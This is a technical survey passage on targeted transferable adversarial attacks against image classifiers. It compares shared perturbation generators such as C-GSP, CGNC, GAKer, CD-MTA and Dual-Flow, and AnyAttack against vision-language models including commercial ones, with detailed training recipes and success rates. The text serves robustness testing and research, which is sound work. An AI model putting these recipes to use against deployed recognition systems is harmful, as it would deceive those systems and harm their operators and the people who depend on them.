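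Dual-Flow also leads on the full ImageNet validation set of 50,000 images, averaging 73.0% from Inception-v3 and 70.9% from ResNet-152, against 54.1% and 58.8% for CGNC. But all of its ordinary victim models are convolutional. With Inception-v3 as the source model, TGAF averages 46.3% on the three transformer-based networks, compared with 35.1% for CGNC. *Dual-Flow* reports no such test, so a tester attacking a transformer can't assume that Dual-Flow would keep its lead.

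### What the two designs cost

TGAF runs the diffusion model once for each class and stores the resulting map. Each map has 16,384 numbers, or about 66 kilobytes at four bytes per number, so maps for all 1,000 ImageNet classes would fit into 66 megabytes. Once the maps are stored, each attack takes one run of a fairly small network.

Dual-Flow needs twelve passes through the diffusion model for every attack, plus the conversion between pixels and latents. The usual test of 8,000 attacks therefore takes 96,000 passes. The forward flow depends only on the photo, so a tester can run it once per photo and reuse the result for all eight targets, which reduces the total to 54,000. Twelve passes is far fewer than the 300 steps of a Logit attack, but each pass runs through a network with hundreds of millions of weights.

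The *Dual-Flow* preprint doesn't report run times, memory use or training hours, and Liu and colleagues give no timings for TGAF, but the training settings allow a rough comparison. Dual-Flow trains for 50,000 steps with eight photos each, or at most 400,000 photos. That is less than a third of one pass through the ImageNet training set, while TGAF makes ten passes. Even if each photo produces six losses, Dual-Flow evaluates the surrogate about 2.4 million times, compared with nearly 13 million for TGAF. Starting from a pretrained diffusion model apparently saves a lot of training data, although each photo requires far more computation.

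Memory may also be a problem. According to *IDATA* (2026), existing diffusion-based attacks backpropagate through the whole denoising process, so the memory they need grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps. Dual-Flow updates the adapter after each reverse step, and its proof treats the image at the start of that step as fixed. An implementation that also treats the image as fixed needs to backpropagate through only one step at a time, which should avoid this growth, but no published measurements confirm it.

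Testers who only want the usual eight classes can skip the training. In *LoRA Weights for Dual-Flow*, Chen, Sun and colleagues offer a shared adapter for each of the two surrogates, along with eight single-class adapters, all built on Stable Diffusion 1.5. They keep the older weights, which reproduce the published results, separate from a newer set, for which they list no success rates.

### Is limited capacity the problem?

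*Dual-Flow* attributes the weak transfer of earlier shared generators to networks that are too small to hold good patterns for many classes at once. This is plausible, but the paper's experiments don't test it, since none of them varies only the size of a generator.

CGNC does well on its own training objective, which would be unlikely if it had too little capacity. It succeeds on about 96% of images on either surrogate, compared with Dual-Flow's 90.1% and 92.4%, so it has enough capacity to fool the surrogate with all eight classes. Patterns that transfer may need more capacity than the crude ones that are enough to fool the surrogate, but these results don't show that.

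Dual-Flow's ablations show that a large generator doesn't guarantee good transfer. The stochastic versions use the same diffusion model, but the best of them averages 46.0% from ResNet-152. The version with the path penalty averages 56.1%, and both score below CGNC, a much smaller network. ESMA's results also show that a small generator doesn't have to transfer badly.

"Capacity" is also ambiguous here, because the whole diffusion model is very large but the attacker trains only the adapter, a small fraction of it. Dual-Flow mostly adds knowledge from pretraining, and a large network trained from random weights might do much worse. Even pretraining doesn't guarantee transfer. Wang and colleagues note that DiffAttack, a per-image attack that manipulates a diffusion model's latents, is harder to notice but fools other models less often, especially convolutional ones.

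The best evidence for the capacity explanation is that specialising Dual-Flow to a single class after shared training adds less than 3 points, so sharing seems to reduce this large model's performance only slightly. A proper test would train the same generator at several widths, or Dual-Flow with several adapter ranks, on one, eight and 100 classes, with equal training per class. If capacity is the limit, the larger versions' advantage over the smaller ones should grow with the number of classes.

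## Choosing how many classes one generator should serve

An attacker targeting all 1,000 ImageNet classes can also split them into groups and train one generator for each group. Yang and colleagues propose 10 to 20 generators, while Fang and colleagues argue that five are enough. The best number depends on how fast the success rate falls as each generator covers more classes, and on how much training the attacker can do.

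### Success as the list grows

Yang and colleagues trained C-GSP, their label-conditioned generator, on different numbers of target classes and measured its success against Inception-v3 and VGG-16. It did well up to a moderate number of classes and then declined, which they attribute to the limited capacity of a single generator. Fang and colleagues repeated the comparison with CGNC, their text-conditioned generator, on six victim models. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, CGNC declined more gradually than C-GSP as classes were added. With ResNet-152, however, its lead over C-GSP was smaller at 200 classes (14.7 points) than at eight (17.9 points), so text conditioning doesn't seem to matter more when there are more classes.

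The 2017 competition's targeted task draws its targets from all 1,000 classes. Yang and colleagues covered them with 20 C-GSP generators, each serving 50 classes. The table compares the results with those of the usual eight-class test and includes the per-image attack Logit as a control. Inception-v3 is the surrogate throughout.

| Victim | C-GSP, 8 classes on one generator (%) | C-GSP, 1,000 classes on 20 generators (%) | Logit, 8 classes (%) | Logit, 1,000 classes (%) |
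|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v4 | 66.9 | 35.9 | 5.6 | 4.7 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 66.6 | 37.4 | 6.5 | 2.4 |
| ResNet-152 | 41.6 | 25.0 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| DenseNet-201 | 46.4 | 26.8 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| GoogLeNet | 40.0 | 22.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| VGG-16 | 45.0 | 26.6 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| **Mean** | 51.1 | 29.1 | 3.2 | 2.0 |

C-GSP's success rate drops from 51.1% with eight classes on one generator to 29.1% with 50, but the two tests also use different target classes, and harder targets could explain much of the drop. Logit optimises every perturbation separately, so sharing a generator can't hurt it, yet its success rate also falls by more than a third. Logit and three older per-image attacks in the same experiments keep between 55% and 70% of their eight-class success rates, and C-GSP keeps 57%. This comparison is only a rough guide, though, because the per-image rates are close to zero, and TTP, with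 a separate generator for each class, lost only about 5 points when Naseer and colleagues went from 10 target classes to 100.

The amount of training per class may also differ. If both generators train for the same number of epochs, a class on a list of 50 appears in 16% as many training examples as a class on a list of eight. So the comparison mixes at least three effects: longer lists, harder targets and less training per class.

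### Splitting 1,000 classes into unlike groups

Yang and colleagues don't assign classes to generators at random. They try to keep similar classes apart, as follows.

1. Take the last layer of the surrogate, which holds one vector of weights $d_c$ for each class $c$. Treat this vector as the position of the class, so that classes with similar weights lie close together.
2. Compute a similarity for every pair of classes,

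$$L_{ij} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|d_i-d_j\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

   which is 1 for identical positions and approaches 0 for distant ones. The width $\sigma$ sets how quickly it falls.

3. Draw 50 classes with a k-determinantal point process (k-DPP), a random draw of exactly $k$ items that favours sets of unlike items.
4. Remove these classes from the pool and repeat until all 1,000 classes have a group.
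5. Train one generator for each group.

The k-DPP draws a set $S$ with probability proportional to $\det(L_S)$, where $L_S$ is the similarity table restricted to the classes in $S$. For two classes with similarity $s$, the determinant is $1-s^2$, which is close to 1 for unlike classes and close to 0 for near-duplicates.

Suppose there are four classes, "sea lion", "dugong", "viaduct" and "suspension bridge", and the attacker wants to split them into two groups of two. Let the similarity be 0.9 between the two animals and between the two structures, and 0.1 for every other pair.

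| Possible first group | Number of such pairs | Determinant | Probability of each pair (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One animal and one structure | 4 | 0.99 | 22.8 |
| Two animals, or two structures | 2 | 0.19 | 4.4 |

The k-DPP therefore draws a mixed pair 91% of the time, compared with 67% for a uniformly random draw. If it draws "sea lion" and "viaduct", then "dugong" and "suspension bridge" form the second group, which is also mixed.

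With 1,000 classes there are about $10^{85}$ possible groups of 50, far too many to list. The algorithm instead breaks the similarity table down into its eigenvectors, the main directions in which the classes vary, and picks 50 at random, favouring those that account for more of the variation. It then draws one class at a time, removing the direction of each chosen class from what remains, so that a close neighbour of that class has little chance of being drawn next.

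This procedure has some weak points. Yang and colleagues give no value for $\sigma$, and if it is very small, all similarities between different classes are close to 0 and the draw becomes almost uniform. Later draws have fewer classes to choose from, and the twentieth group takes the 50 that are left. No partition can keep all similar classes apart. ImageNet includes more than 100 breeds of dog, so with 20 generators at least one must handle six or more.

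### Do similar classes interfere?

Yang and colleagues compared a generator trained on classes selected by a k-DPP with one trained on classes that lie close together. With the similar classes, the training loss converged less well and the perturbations transferred less often.

*Any Target Can be Offense* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar result with another selection method. The method averages the image features of each class, starts from a random class, and repeatedly adds the class that is least similar on average to those already chosen. Compared with a random list, this raised the success rate of attacks transferred from ResNet-50 to ResNet-152 by 16.5 points on the classes used in training. The paper's generator, GAKer, takes a photo of the target class instead of a label, so the benefit isn't specific to C-GSP.

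Yang and colleagues explain their result by "mutual influence" among the classes on a list. They don't spell out how this works, but the cross-entropy loss suggests one possibility. Early in training, a generator may draw the same vague sea mammal for both "sea lion" and "dugong", and the surrogate may give each class a probability of 0.5. The derivatives of the loss with respect to the two scores are then

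$$\left(\frac{\partial\mathrm{CE}}{\partial z_{\text{sea lion}}},\ \frac{\partial\mathrm{CE}}{\partial z_{\text{dugong}}}\right) = \begin{cases}(-0.5,\ +0.5) & \text{if the target is "sea lion"},\\ (+0.5,\ -0.5) & \text{if the target is "dugong"}.\end{cases}$$

The two targets pull the shared pattern in opposite directions, and in a batch with equal numbers of both, the pulls cancel. The generator improves only to the extent that it learns to produce different patterns for the two class codes. A pattern that works for both "sea lion" and "viaduct" is harder to find, so the generator is less likely to produce a compromise pattern for them.

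However, similar classes may also be harder targets for a generator that serves only one of them. Apart from a constant, the surrogate's score for a class is $d_c\cdot h$, where $h$ is the vector of features that enters the last layer. The lead of "sea lion" over "dugong" is then

$$z_{\text{sea lion}}-z_{\text{dugong}} = (d_{\text{sea lion}}-d_{\text{dugong}})\cdot h.$$

The closer the two weight vectors are, the further the features have to move to produce the same lead. This is true even if "dugong" isn't one of the generator's target classes, because the classifier always scores it.

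Both experiments changed the training and test classes together, so their results could reflect either interference or harder targets. A cleaner test would put "sea lion" on two lists of equal length, one of similar animals and one of unlike classes, and measure success only on "sea lion". Neither Yang and colleagues nor Sun and colleagues report such a test. Choosing unlike classes is still a sensible precaution, since it takes almost no work compared with training.

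### Two hundred classes on one generator

Sun and colleagues also trained three shared generators, C-GSP (which they call HGN), ESMA and their own GAKer, on the same 200 classes. On ten of these classes, they compared GAKer with ten separate TTP generators. Their published averages include the surrogate network, but the averages below cover only the seven other networks, among them two vision transformers and CLIP.

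| Surrogate | C-GSP, 200 classes (%) | ESMA, 200 classes (%) | GAKer, 200 classes (%) | Ten TTP generators, 10 classes (%) | The same GAKer generator, same 10 classes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 35.6 | 56.5 | 53.3 | 52.9 | 60.7 |
| VGG-19 | 15.4 | 16.3 | 16.0 | 28.2 | 15.8 |
| DenseNet-121 | 29.8 | 24.5 | 44.9 | 60.1 | 54.6 |

With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, a generator that serves 200 classes beats separate generators by about 8 points. It loses with the other two surrogates, by 12 points with VGG-19 and 5 with DenseNet-121. Whether sharing is worthwhile evidently depends on more than the number of classes.

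With 200 classes, C-GSP still succeeds on 87 to 90% of images against its own surrogate models, not far below the 93% for eight classes in Yang and colleagues' experiments. Like CGNC's results on eight classes, this makes it unlikely that the generator has run out of capacity, although limited capacity could still reduce transfer to other models.

Fang and colleagues go further and claim that, with Inception-v3 as the surrogate, five CGNC generators with 200 classes each perform about as well as 20 C-GSP generators with 50 each. This is plausible because CGNC's success falls more slowly as classes are added, but their curves showing that decline are the only evidence they give. They don't report a 1,000-class test with all five generators, or say how they would divide the classes. Using five groups of 200 instead of 20 groups of 50 must also put more classes that resemble each other in the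 same group.

There is little evidence on this point for the newest designs. The published success rates for Liu and colleagues' TGAF and *Dual-Flow*, both from 2025, cover only the usual eight classes. In *Breaking Dataset Boundaries*, Gonçalves, Miyazaki and Omachi (2025) trained one generator on 200 classes, but their ImageNet success rates are for the 800 classes outside that list. It is therefore unclear whether Dual-Flow would still outperform CGNC with 200 target classes.

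### What it costs to cover 1,000 classes

We assume that every generator, however many target classes it serves, trains for ten epochs on ImageNet's roughly 1.28 million training photos, as CGNC and the TGAF generator of Liu and colleagues do. We also assume that each photo needs one forward and backward pass through the surrogate, taking 13 milliseconds as before, and that each generator has 7.8 million weights, as TTP's do.

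| Generators | Classes on each | Epochs in total | Training examples per class | Surrogate computation on one processor | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 10 | 12,800 | 1.9 days | 31 MB |
| 5 | 200 | 50 | 64,000 | 9.6 days | 156 MB |
| 20 | 50 | 200 | 256,000 | 39 days | 624 MB |
| 1,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 12.8 million | 5.3 years | 31 GB |

As before, the times exclude the generator's computation and would be shorter on faster hardware. The number of generators hardly matters at run time, because each attack uses only the one that serves its target class.

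Using more generators also gives each class more training. Twenty generators may beat one simply because they train for 200 epochs in total instead of ten. A fair comparison would train the single generator for 200 epochs too, so that each class gets 256,000 examples either way. If the single generator then did as well as the twenty, splitting the classes among generators would be unnecessary.

Training five CGNC generators takes half as much surrogate computation as training 20 C-GSP generators. The fraction is half rather than a quarter because CGNC also trains on an altered copy of each photo, which doubles the passes through the surrogate.

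As with single-target generators, training saves computation only over many attacks. Training 20 generators takes as many surrogate passes as about 850,000 Logit attacks, or 850 photos for each of the 1,000 classes. With five generators that use one pass per photo, training takes as many passes as attacking about 210 photos per class. For a single run of the 2017 task, which has 1,000 photos, the only reason to train generators is a higher success rate.

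### How to choose the number

A tester with a new surrogate should measure a curve for it, because published curves aren't enough to choose how many classes one generator should serve. This takes a few trial runs, which together require far less training than a full set of 20 generators.

1. **Fix the classes to test.** Choose about 50 and include them in every training list. Sun and colleagues took this approach when they varied the list from 10 to 500 classes but always tested the same ten. If the tested classes change with the length of the list, the curve mixes the effect of sharing with the difficulty of the targets.
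2. **Train on lists of increasing length.** Start with the 50 test classes and extend the list to 200 and then 500, adding unlike classes each time. At ten epochs each, the three runs take 30 epochs, against 200 for 20 generators.
3. **Plot success on a held-out victim.** This is a network that serves neither as the surrogate nor as a victim in the final test. Otherwise the tester picks the number that happens to suit the final victims, and the reported success rate will be too high.
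4. **Plot success on the surrogate as well.** If both curves fall, train the longest list for more epochs before blaming capacity. If only the held-out victim's curve falls, the generator still fits the surrogate but its patterns transfer less well.

The longest list that keeps success acceptable is then the cheapest choice.

Testing on 50 classes gives a more reliable average than testing on eight because success varies so much between targets. For CGNC with ResNet-152 as the surrogate, the standard deviation across the usual eight classes is about 11 points. If we treat those classes as a random sample, the standard error is about 4 points for an average over eight classes and would be about 1.6 points for an average over 50.

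The mean can also hide classes on which the generator almost always fails. A generator that succeeds on 55% of images for 45 classes and 5% for the other five has the same mean as one that succeeds on 50% for every class. A tester who used the first generator would conclude that the victim is nearly safe from attacks towards those five classes, when the generator is just bad at them. Which classes are weak also depends on the surrogate. Of CGNC's eight target classes, the one with the lowest success rate is "barometer" with ResNet-152 but "pickelhaube" (a spiked helmet) with Inception-v3, at 38.8%.

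The worst tenth of the classes at each list length are therefore worth recording, along with what the victim outputs when attacks targeting them fail. If "sea lion" attacks often produce "dugong", and both are on the same list, moving one of them to another generator may help. If the victim still outputs the image's original class, such as "panda", the pattern is too weak, and more training on the target class is a better remedy.

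## Reaching target classes that were not in the training data

An attacker who has trained a shared generator on 200 classes may later want to target a class outside that set, such as "dugong". A label-conditioned generator such as C-GSP multiplies the one-hot label $\mathbb{1}_c$ by a weight matrix $W$, which selects column $c$ of $W$. Training adjusts that column only when class $c$ comes up as a target, so the column for "dugong" keeps its random starting values, and the attacker has to retrain with "dugong" included. Sun and colleagues found that C-GSP, trained on 200 ImageNet classes, reached the other 800 in at most 0.15% of attempts without retraining, compared with 0.1% for random guessing.

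A text prompt exists for any class, but it offers limited help in reaching classes that were not in the training data. Gonçalves and colleagues trained CGNC on the same 200 classes, and on networks other than the surrogate it reached the other 800 in at most 2.1% of attempts. Their training set of 65,000 photos, about a twentieth of the data in the original work, may have limited CGNC's performance. But even with more photos, the generator would have been trained on only 200 different sentence embeddings, which gives it little basis for learning a general rule for turning an embedding into a pattern.

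An example photo of the target can replace the label or the text. With 325 photos for each of 200 classes, the generator is trained on 65,000 different conditions, which are much harder to memorise one by one. At run time the attacker supplies a single photo of the target, such as a dugong. Gonçalves and colleagues argue that this is realistic because someone who wants a face recognition system to mistake them for a particular person presumably has a photo of that person.

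### GAKer: injecting the features of an example photo

GAKer, the generator of Sun and colleagues, handles a panda photo and an example photo of a dugong in four steps.

1. Run the dugong photo through the surrogate without its last layer. The output is a feature vector, which describes the photo before the surrogate turns it into class scores.
2. Pass this vector through two small learned layers.
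3. Feed the panda photo to the generator. At each of its residual blocks, another small layer resizes the dugong vector to fit, and the block combines it with the panda's features. The target therefore enters at every depth of the network.
4. Clip the resulting picture to the usual budget.

The loss compares directions in the surrogate's feature space. With $h$ for the surrogate without its last layer, $x_t$ for the example photo, $x'$ for the perturbed photo and $\delta = x'-x$, it is

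$$\mathcal{L} = D\big(h(x'),h(x_t)\big) + 0.5\,D\big(h(\delta),h(x_t)\big), \qquad D(a,b) = 1-\frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}.$$

The first term makes the perturbed panda resemble the dugong photo to the surrogate, and the second does the same for the perturbation alone. Neither term uses a class label, so the formula works for any photo.

Sun and colleagues trained GAKer for 20 epochs on 200 ImageNet classes. From ResNet-50 to VGG-19, it succeeded on 82.2% of images for these known classes and 26.0% for the 800 unknown ones. On the vision transformer ViT, the rate fell from 20.8% to 1.4%. (The running text of the paper gives 41.69% for unknown classes on VGG-19, but according to its own results table this is the rate on the surrogate.)

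Training GAKer on more classes improves its attacks on target classes that were not in the training data. With 10 or 50 training classes, it rarely got images classified as one of these unknown targets. With 500, it succeeded on 49.5% of images against the surrogate model. Sun and colleagues chose 200 because using more gave only a small gain for the extra training.

### CD-MTA: keeping the layout of the example

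GAKer reduces the dugong photo to a list of numbers, which the generator then applies across the whole picture. CD-MTA (Cross-Domain Multi-Targeted Attack), by Gonçalves and colleagues, keeps the photo's layout. A single trainable encoder turns both the panda and the dugong into feature maps of 56 by 56 positions with 256 channels. The feature injection module then merges them. It processes the two maps in parallel and repeatedly adjusts the panda's map $z_s$ with the dugong's map $z_t$:

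$$z_s \leftarrow \gamma(z_t)\cdot\frac{z_s-\mu}{\sigma} + \beta(z_t).$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the panda's features at each position, and learned convolutions compute $\gamma$ and $\beta$ from the dugong's map. $\gamma$ and $\beta$ have a separate value for every position and channel, so a flipper in the lower left of the dugong photo mainly changes the lower left of the panda's map. A decoder turns the result into a perturbation, and the method then blurs the perturbed picture and clips it to the usual budget.

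CD-MTA's loss also avoids class scores:

$$\mathcal{L} = 10\Big[1-\cos\big(f_l(x'),f_l(x_t)\big)\Big] + \Big[1-\cos\big(E(x'),E(x_t)\big)\Big],$$

where $f_l$ is a middle layer of the surrogate and $E$ is the generator's own encoder. Without the first term the attack fails almost completely. The second term matters little against most convolutional victims, but with ResNet-50 as the surrogate it roughly doubles success on ViT (from 4.1% to 8.9%) and DeiT, another transformer (from 7.9% to 15.1%). The choice of layer is important too. Layers with 14 by 14 positions worked best on unseen ImageNet classes. The final scores did worse, probably because they are too closely tied to the surrogate's own classes.

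The next table compares the results for seen and unseen classes. Each figure is an average over six networks other than the surrogate, including ViT and DeiT. All four generators were trained on 200 classes. A dash means no figure has been published for that case.

| Surrogate | Target classes | C-GSP, label (%) | CGNC, text (%) | GAKer, photo (%) | CD-MTA, photo (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 200 seen | 40.4 | – | 58.8 | – |
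| ResNet-50 | 800 unseen | 0.1 | 1.1 | 14.2 | 26.0 |
| VGG-19 | 200 seen | 17.4 | – | 17.9 | – |
| VGG-19 | 800 unseen | 0.1 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 17.1 |
| DenseNet-121 | 200 seen | 34.0 | – | 49.7 | – |
| DenseNet-121 | 800 unseen | 0.0 | 1.0 | 13.8 | 26.3 |

CD-MTA clearly leads on unseen classes, though probably by less than the table shows. Gonçalves and colleagues copied most of GAKer's figures from the original paper, so the two methods may not have been tested on identical victim models. They took two of those figures, for attacks from VGG-19 on ViT and DeiT, from the wrong columns, and I have corrected them here. The ResNet-152 results look suspicious because, in attacks from VGG-19, GAKer does half as well on it as on ResNet-50, while CD-MTA does equally well on both. Without ResNet-152, CD-MTA's lead shrinks to between 7 and 9 points.

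CD-MTA also trains faster. With VGG-19 as the surrogate, training took about 73 hours on one graphics card, compared with 205 for GAKer and 277 for CGNC. CD-MTA can also train on several surrogates at once, which GAKer's design makes difficult. Using three surrogates raised success on unseen ImageNet classes by about 10 points on average.

Gonçalves and colleagues think that the older generators overfit to their training classes. They aimed 40,000 attacks per method at unseen classes and looked at the images that the victim model misclassified. With CGNC and GAKer, the model assigned about 30% of these images to one of the 200 training classes. With CD-MTA and random noise, the share was about 20%, as expected by chance for 200 classes out of 1,000.

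This is weaker evidence than it looks. If the count includes successful attacks, a generator that succeeds more often will send fewer images to the training classes. For example, if 30% of the misclassified images were successes and 20% of all misclassified images landed in the training classes, then about 29% of the failures landed there, which is similar to the share for CGNC and GAKer.

### Victims with different classes

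The harder test uses victim models trained on seven other datasets, whose classes the ImageNet surrogate was not trained to distinguish. The datasets come from *Beyond ImageNet Attack* (2022), a study of untargeted attacks. Three require fine distinctions between bird species, car models or aircraft types. The other four contain small images of everyday objects or house numbers.

These success rates need a baseline, because some victims have only ten classes. Each test pairs a photo with a target from a different class. If an attack ignores its target, and the victim misclassifies a fraction $e$ of the perturbed photos among $K$ classes, the expected success rate is

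$$\frac{e}{K-1} \le \frac{1}{K-1}.$$

With ten classes, an attack can therefore score up to 11.1% without any control over the output. The table gives this limit beside the results with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The rates for birds, aircraft and cars are averages over three victim models.

| Victim's dataset | Classes | Limit without control (%) | CGNC (%) | GAKer (%) | CD-MTA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
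| CUB-200-2011 (birds) | 200 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 9.4 |
| FGVC Aircraft | 100 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 15.0 |
| Stanford Cars | 196 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 12.1 |
| CIFAR-100 (objects) | 100 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 10 | 11.1 | 9.9 | 3.6 | 11.8 |
| STL-10 (objects) | 10 | 11.1 | 10.2 | 3.9 | 6.7 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 10 | 11.1 | 9.9 | 2.0 | 19.3 |

CD-MTA evidently controls the output on birds, aircraft, cars and house numbers, and to some extent on CIFAR-100. Its CIFAR-10 result is barely above the limit, and it shows no sign of control on STL-10. CGNC scores higher on STL-10, but its rate is also below the limit.

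### Did earlier tests leak the target classes?

Several earlier papers also call their targeted attacks "cross-domain". Gonçalves and colleagues object that these attacks rely on knowledge of the victim's classes, because their surrogate was trained on the same dataset as the victim. An attacker would have no such surrogate if the victim's training data were private.

Gonçalves and colleagues are mostly right about the facts. Even when TTP's generator learns from paintings, its surrogate and its photos of the target class come from ImageNet. But Naseer and colleagues state this openly. They use "cross-domain" to refer to the pictures that the generator learns to perturb, and they never claim that the victim's data is secret. The difference is in what the attacker is allowed to have, whereas "leakage" suggests a mistake in the experiment. Wang and colleagues had already raised the objection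 in 2023 when they introduced TTAA, although Gonçalves and colleagues count TTAA among the attacks that leak.

CGNC learns about the target classes from CLIP's text embeddings and the surrogate's class scores. Fang and colleagues use unlabelled photos only as pictures to perturb, so Gonçalves and colleagues are wrong to write that CGNC uses all the images of the unknown dataset to learn the target classes. The main criticism still holds, because the class scores require a surrogate trained to recognise the target class.

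With GAKer, the problem arises at run time, because the network that extracts features from the dugong photo has already learned to recognise dugongs and the other 799 "unknown" classes. GAKer fails almost completely on the seven other datasets, which is consistent with its relying on that earlier training.

CD-MTA doesn't fully avoid this problem either. Its surrogate was also trained on labeled images from all 1,000 ImageNet classes, and the generator trains against that surrogate's features, so the 800 classes are new only to the generator. However, CD-MTA doesn't need the surrogate after training.

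The tests on birds, cars and aircraft are cleaner, but not fully independent of ImageNet. According to tgoncalv's code page, *Cross-Domain Multi-Targeted Attack (CD-MTA)*, the victim models in these tests use weights from DCL, a method for training classifiers to tell similar classes apart. *Destruction and Construction Learning for Fine-grained Image Recognition*, which introduced DCL, starts its networks from ImageNet weights. Victim and surrogate therefore probably share much of what they learned early in training. Sharing an architecture doesn't seem to help the attack, since CD-MTA gets ResNet-50 victims to predict the target class more often when the surrogate is DenseNet-121 than when it is ResNet-50. A stricter test would use victims trained from scratch on private photos.

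### AnyAttack: any image as the target

*AnyAttack* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2024) uses no class list, even during training. It attacks vision-language models, which take a picture and text as input and can, for example, describe the picture or answer questions about it.

A frozen CLIP image network turns the target image into a vector of 512 numbers, and a trainable decoder turns this vector into a perturbation. The decoder never receives the photo under attack, so the attacker can compute one perturbation for a dugong picture and add it to any photo. During training, the method adds each perturbation to unrelated images and feeds the results back to CLIP. For a batch of $n$ target images with vectors $z_i$, and perturbed images with vectors $z_i'$, all scaled to length 1, the loss is

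$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{\exp(z_i\cdot z_i'/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}\exp(z_i\cdot z_j'/\tau)}.$$

The loss falls when each target is closer to its own perturbed image than to the others in the batch. As the temperature $\tau$ drops from 1 to 0.07 during training, the loss gives more weight to the most similar wrong matches. Zhang and colleagues trained for 520,000 steps on LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million web images, without using labels. They then trained the decoder further on smaller datasets, with two additional surrogates.

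Without a class list, success has to be defined differently for each task. The table compares AnyAttack with the best older attack in the same experiments, all at the usual perturbation budget.

| Victim or task | What counts as success | AnyAttack (%) | Best older attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caption search with CLIP ViT-L/14 | A caption of the target image ranks first | 12.0 | 5.4 |
| Matching pictures and statements (SNLI-VE) | The model judges the target's description correctly | 44.8 | 24.8 |
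| Gemini 1.5 Flash | The model rates the text "highly" or "partially" relevant | 31 | 5 |
| GPT-4o mini | The same | 38 | 28 |

"Partially relevant" is a lenient standard, but leniency alone can't explain these rates, because the weakest attacks in the comparison scored only 0 to 2% on the two commercial models. The additional surrogates explain much of AnyAttack's lead. On ViT-L/14, AnyAttack averaged 33.7% over all search measures with them and 17.3% without them, compared with 15.2% for the best older attack.

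Yes-or-no questions can be more misleading. Sun and colleagues asked the vision-language model Qwen-VL whether GAKer's perturbed images contained the target class, and it answered "yes" for 52.6% of the images with unknown target classes. It failed to recognise the original class in only 33.8%, so it must have reported both classes for at least 18% of the images. These rates aren't comparable with the success rates above, because a classifier can output only one class.

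An image is also a less exact target than a sentence. *VisInject* (2026) points out that AnyAttack has no built-in way to make a model output a chosen phrase. *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (2026) likewise replaces the class with a "threat image", and trains a generator to match that image's features. The attacker doesn't need to know what the victim will use the features for, but does need the victim's encoder, which makes the attack easier than in a black-box setting.

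### What an open target list costs

A generator that accepts any target class need not be much less effective on the classes it was trained on. On 200 training classes, GAKer compares well with ESMA and C-GSP, although these generators differ in many ways besides conditioning. Isolating the effect of conditioning would require retraining GAKer with a learned code for each class in place of the photo. For CD-MTA, any loss of effectiveness is unknown without figures for the training classes.

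GAKer's success rate on unseen classes is only a quarter to a third of its rate on seen ones. CD-MTA's rates on unseen classes are 14 points below C-GSP's on seen classes with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, but the two are nearly equal with VGG-19. A tester who knows the target classes in advance is therefore better off training the generator on them. Specifying the target with an example photo is more useful when new targets keep arriving or when the victim's training data is private.

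It is still unknown how much depends on the choice of example photo. Sun and colleagues found that the quality of the training examples matters a great deal. GAKer did better when trained on photos that were easy to classify than on photos in which the object was blurred or partly hidden. It did best with 325 photos per class and slightly worse with more, possibly because the extra photos were poorer. But neither Sun and colleagues nor Gonçalves and colleagues varied the photo used at run time.

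I expect the choice of example image to matter there too. If the dugong shares the picture with a diver, both generators receive the diver's features as part of the target. With CD-MTA, the dugong's position may matter as well. A tester can measure this by attacking the same photos with, say, ten different examples of each class and reporting both the mean and the spread. An attacker would pick the best example, so an average over random ones can make the victim look safer than it is. The tester should choose the best example using a held-out network, because trying examples on the victim would turn the test into a query attack.

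## Specialising a shared generator to one class by masked fine-tuning

A shared generator divides its training among all its target classes. CGNC, the text-conditioned generator of Fang and colleagues, trains for ten epochs on ImageNet, so each of its eight classes gets only 1.25 epochs' worth of examples. A tester who cares about a few classes can fine-tune a separate copy of the finished generator for each one. Plain fine-tuning sometimes makes the attack worse, so Fang and colleagues blank out random patches of the perturbation during fine-tuning.

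### The procedure

To specialise CGNC to "sea lion", the attacker proceeds as follows.

1. Copy the weights of the trained shared generator.
2. Fix the prompt to "a photo of a sea lion", so that every photo in every batch has the same target.
3. Run a batch of photos through the generator, which outputs one perturbation for each.
4. Set random patches of each perturbation to zero. The mask ratio is 0.2, so about a fifth of the perturbation disappears.
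5. Add the rest to the photos, compute the surrogate's cross-entropy loss for "sea lion" and update the generator.
6. Continue for five epochs at the same learning rate as in the shared training, 0.0002.

With $M$ for a random mask of zeros and ones and $e_c$ for the fixed text embedding, the objective is

$$\min_w \; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{X}}\;\mathbb{E}_{M}\Big[\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x+M\odot G_w(x,e_c)),\,c\big)\Big],$$

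where $\odot$ multiplies the two grids entry by entry. Without the mask, this is the ordinary objective of a single-target generator. The only other difference is that the weights start from the shared generator instead of random values.

The mask applies only during training, and at run time the generator adds its whole perturbation to the photo. The attacker starts from the shared weights for each class, so eight classes require eight separate generators. The paper doesn't give the patch size, so anyone repeating the procedure has to look it up in the published code.

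### Why blanking patches helps

Fang and colleagues attribute the failures of plain fine-tuning to overfitting, which they say happens partly because the perturbation sometimes relies heavily on a few regions of the image. They take this explanation from Wang and colleagues, who used the same kind of mask in their single-target method, TTAA.

A small example shows how the mask discourages such perturbations. Suppose the image has five regions, and each adds some amount to the lead $s$ of "sea lion" over the panda class. The clean photo has a lead of −5. If only these two classes matter, the surrogate's loss is $\log(1+e^{-s})$. One perturbation adds 10 in a single region, and another adds 2 in each of the five. Without a mask, both raise the lead to +5 and give a loss of 0.007.

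Now let the mask blank one region at random in each training step.

| Perturbation | Lead after masking | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10 in one region | +5 in four steps out of five, −5 in the fifth | 1.01 |
| 2 in each region | always +3 | 0.05 |

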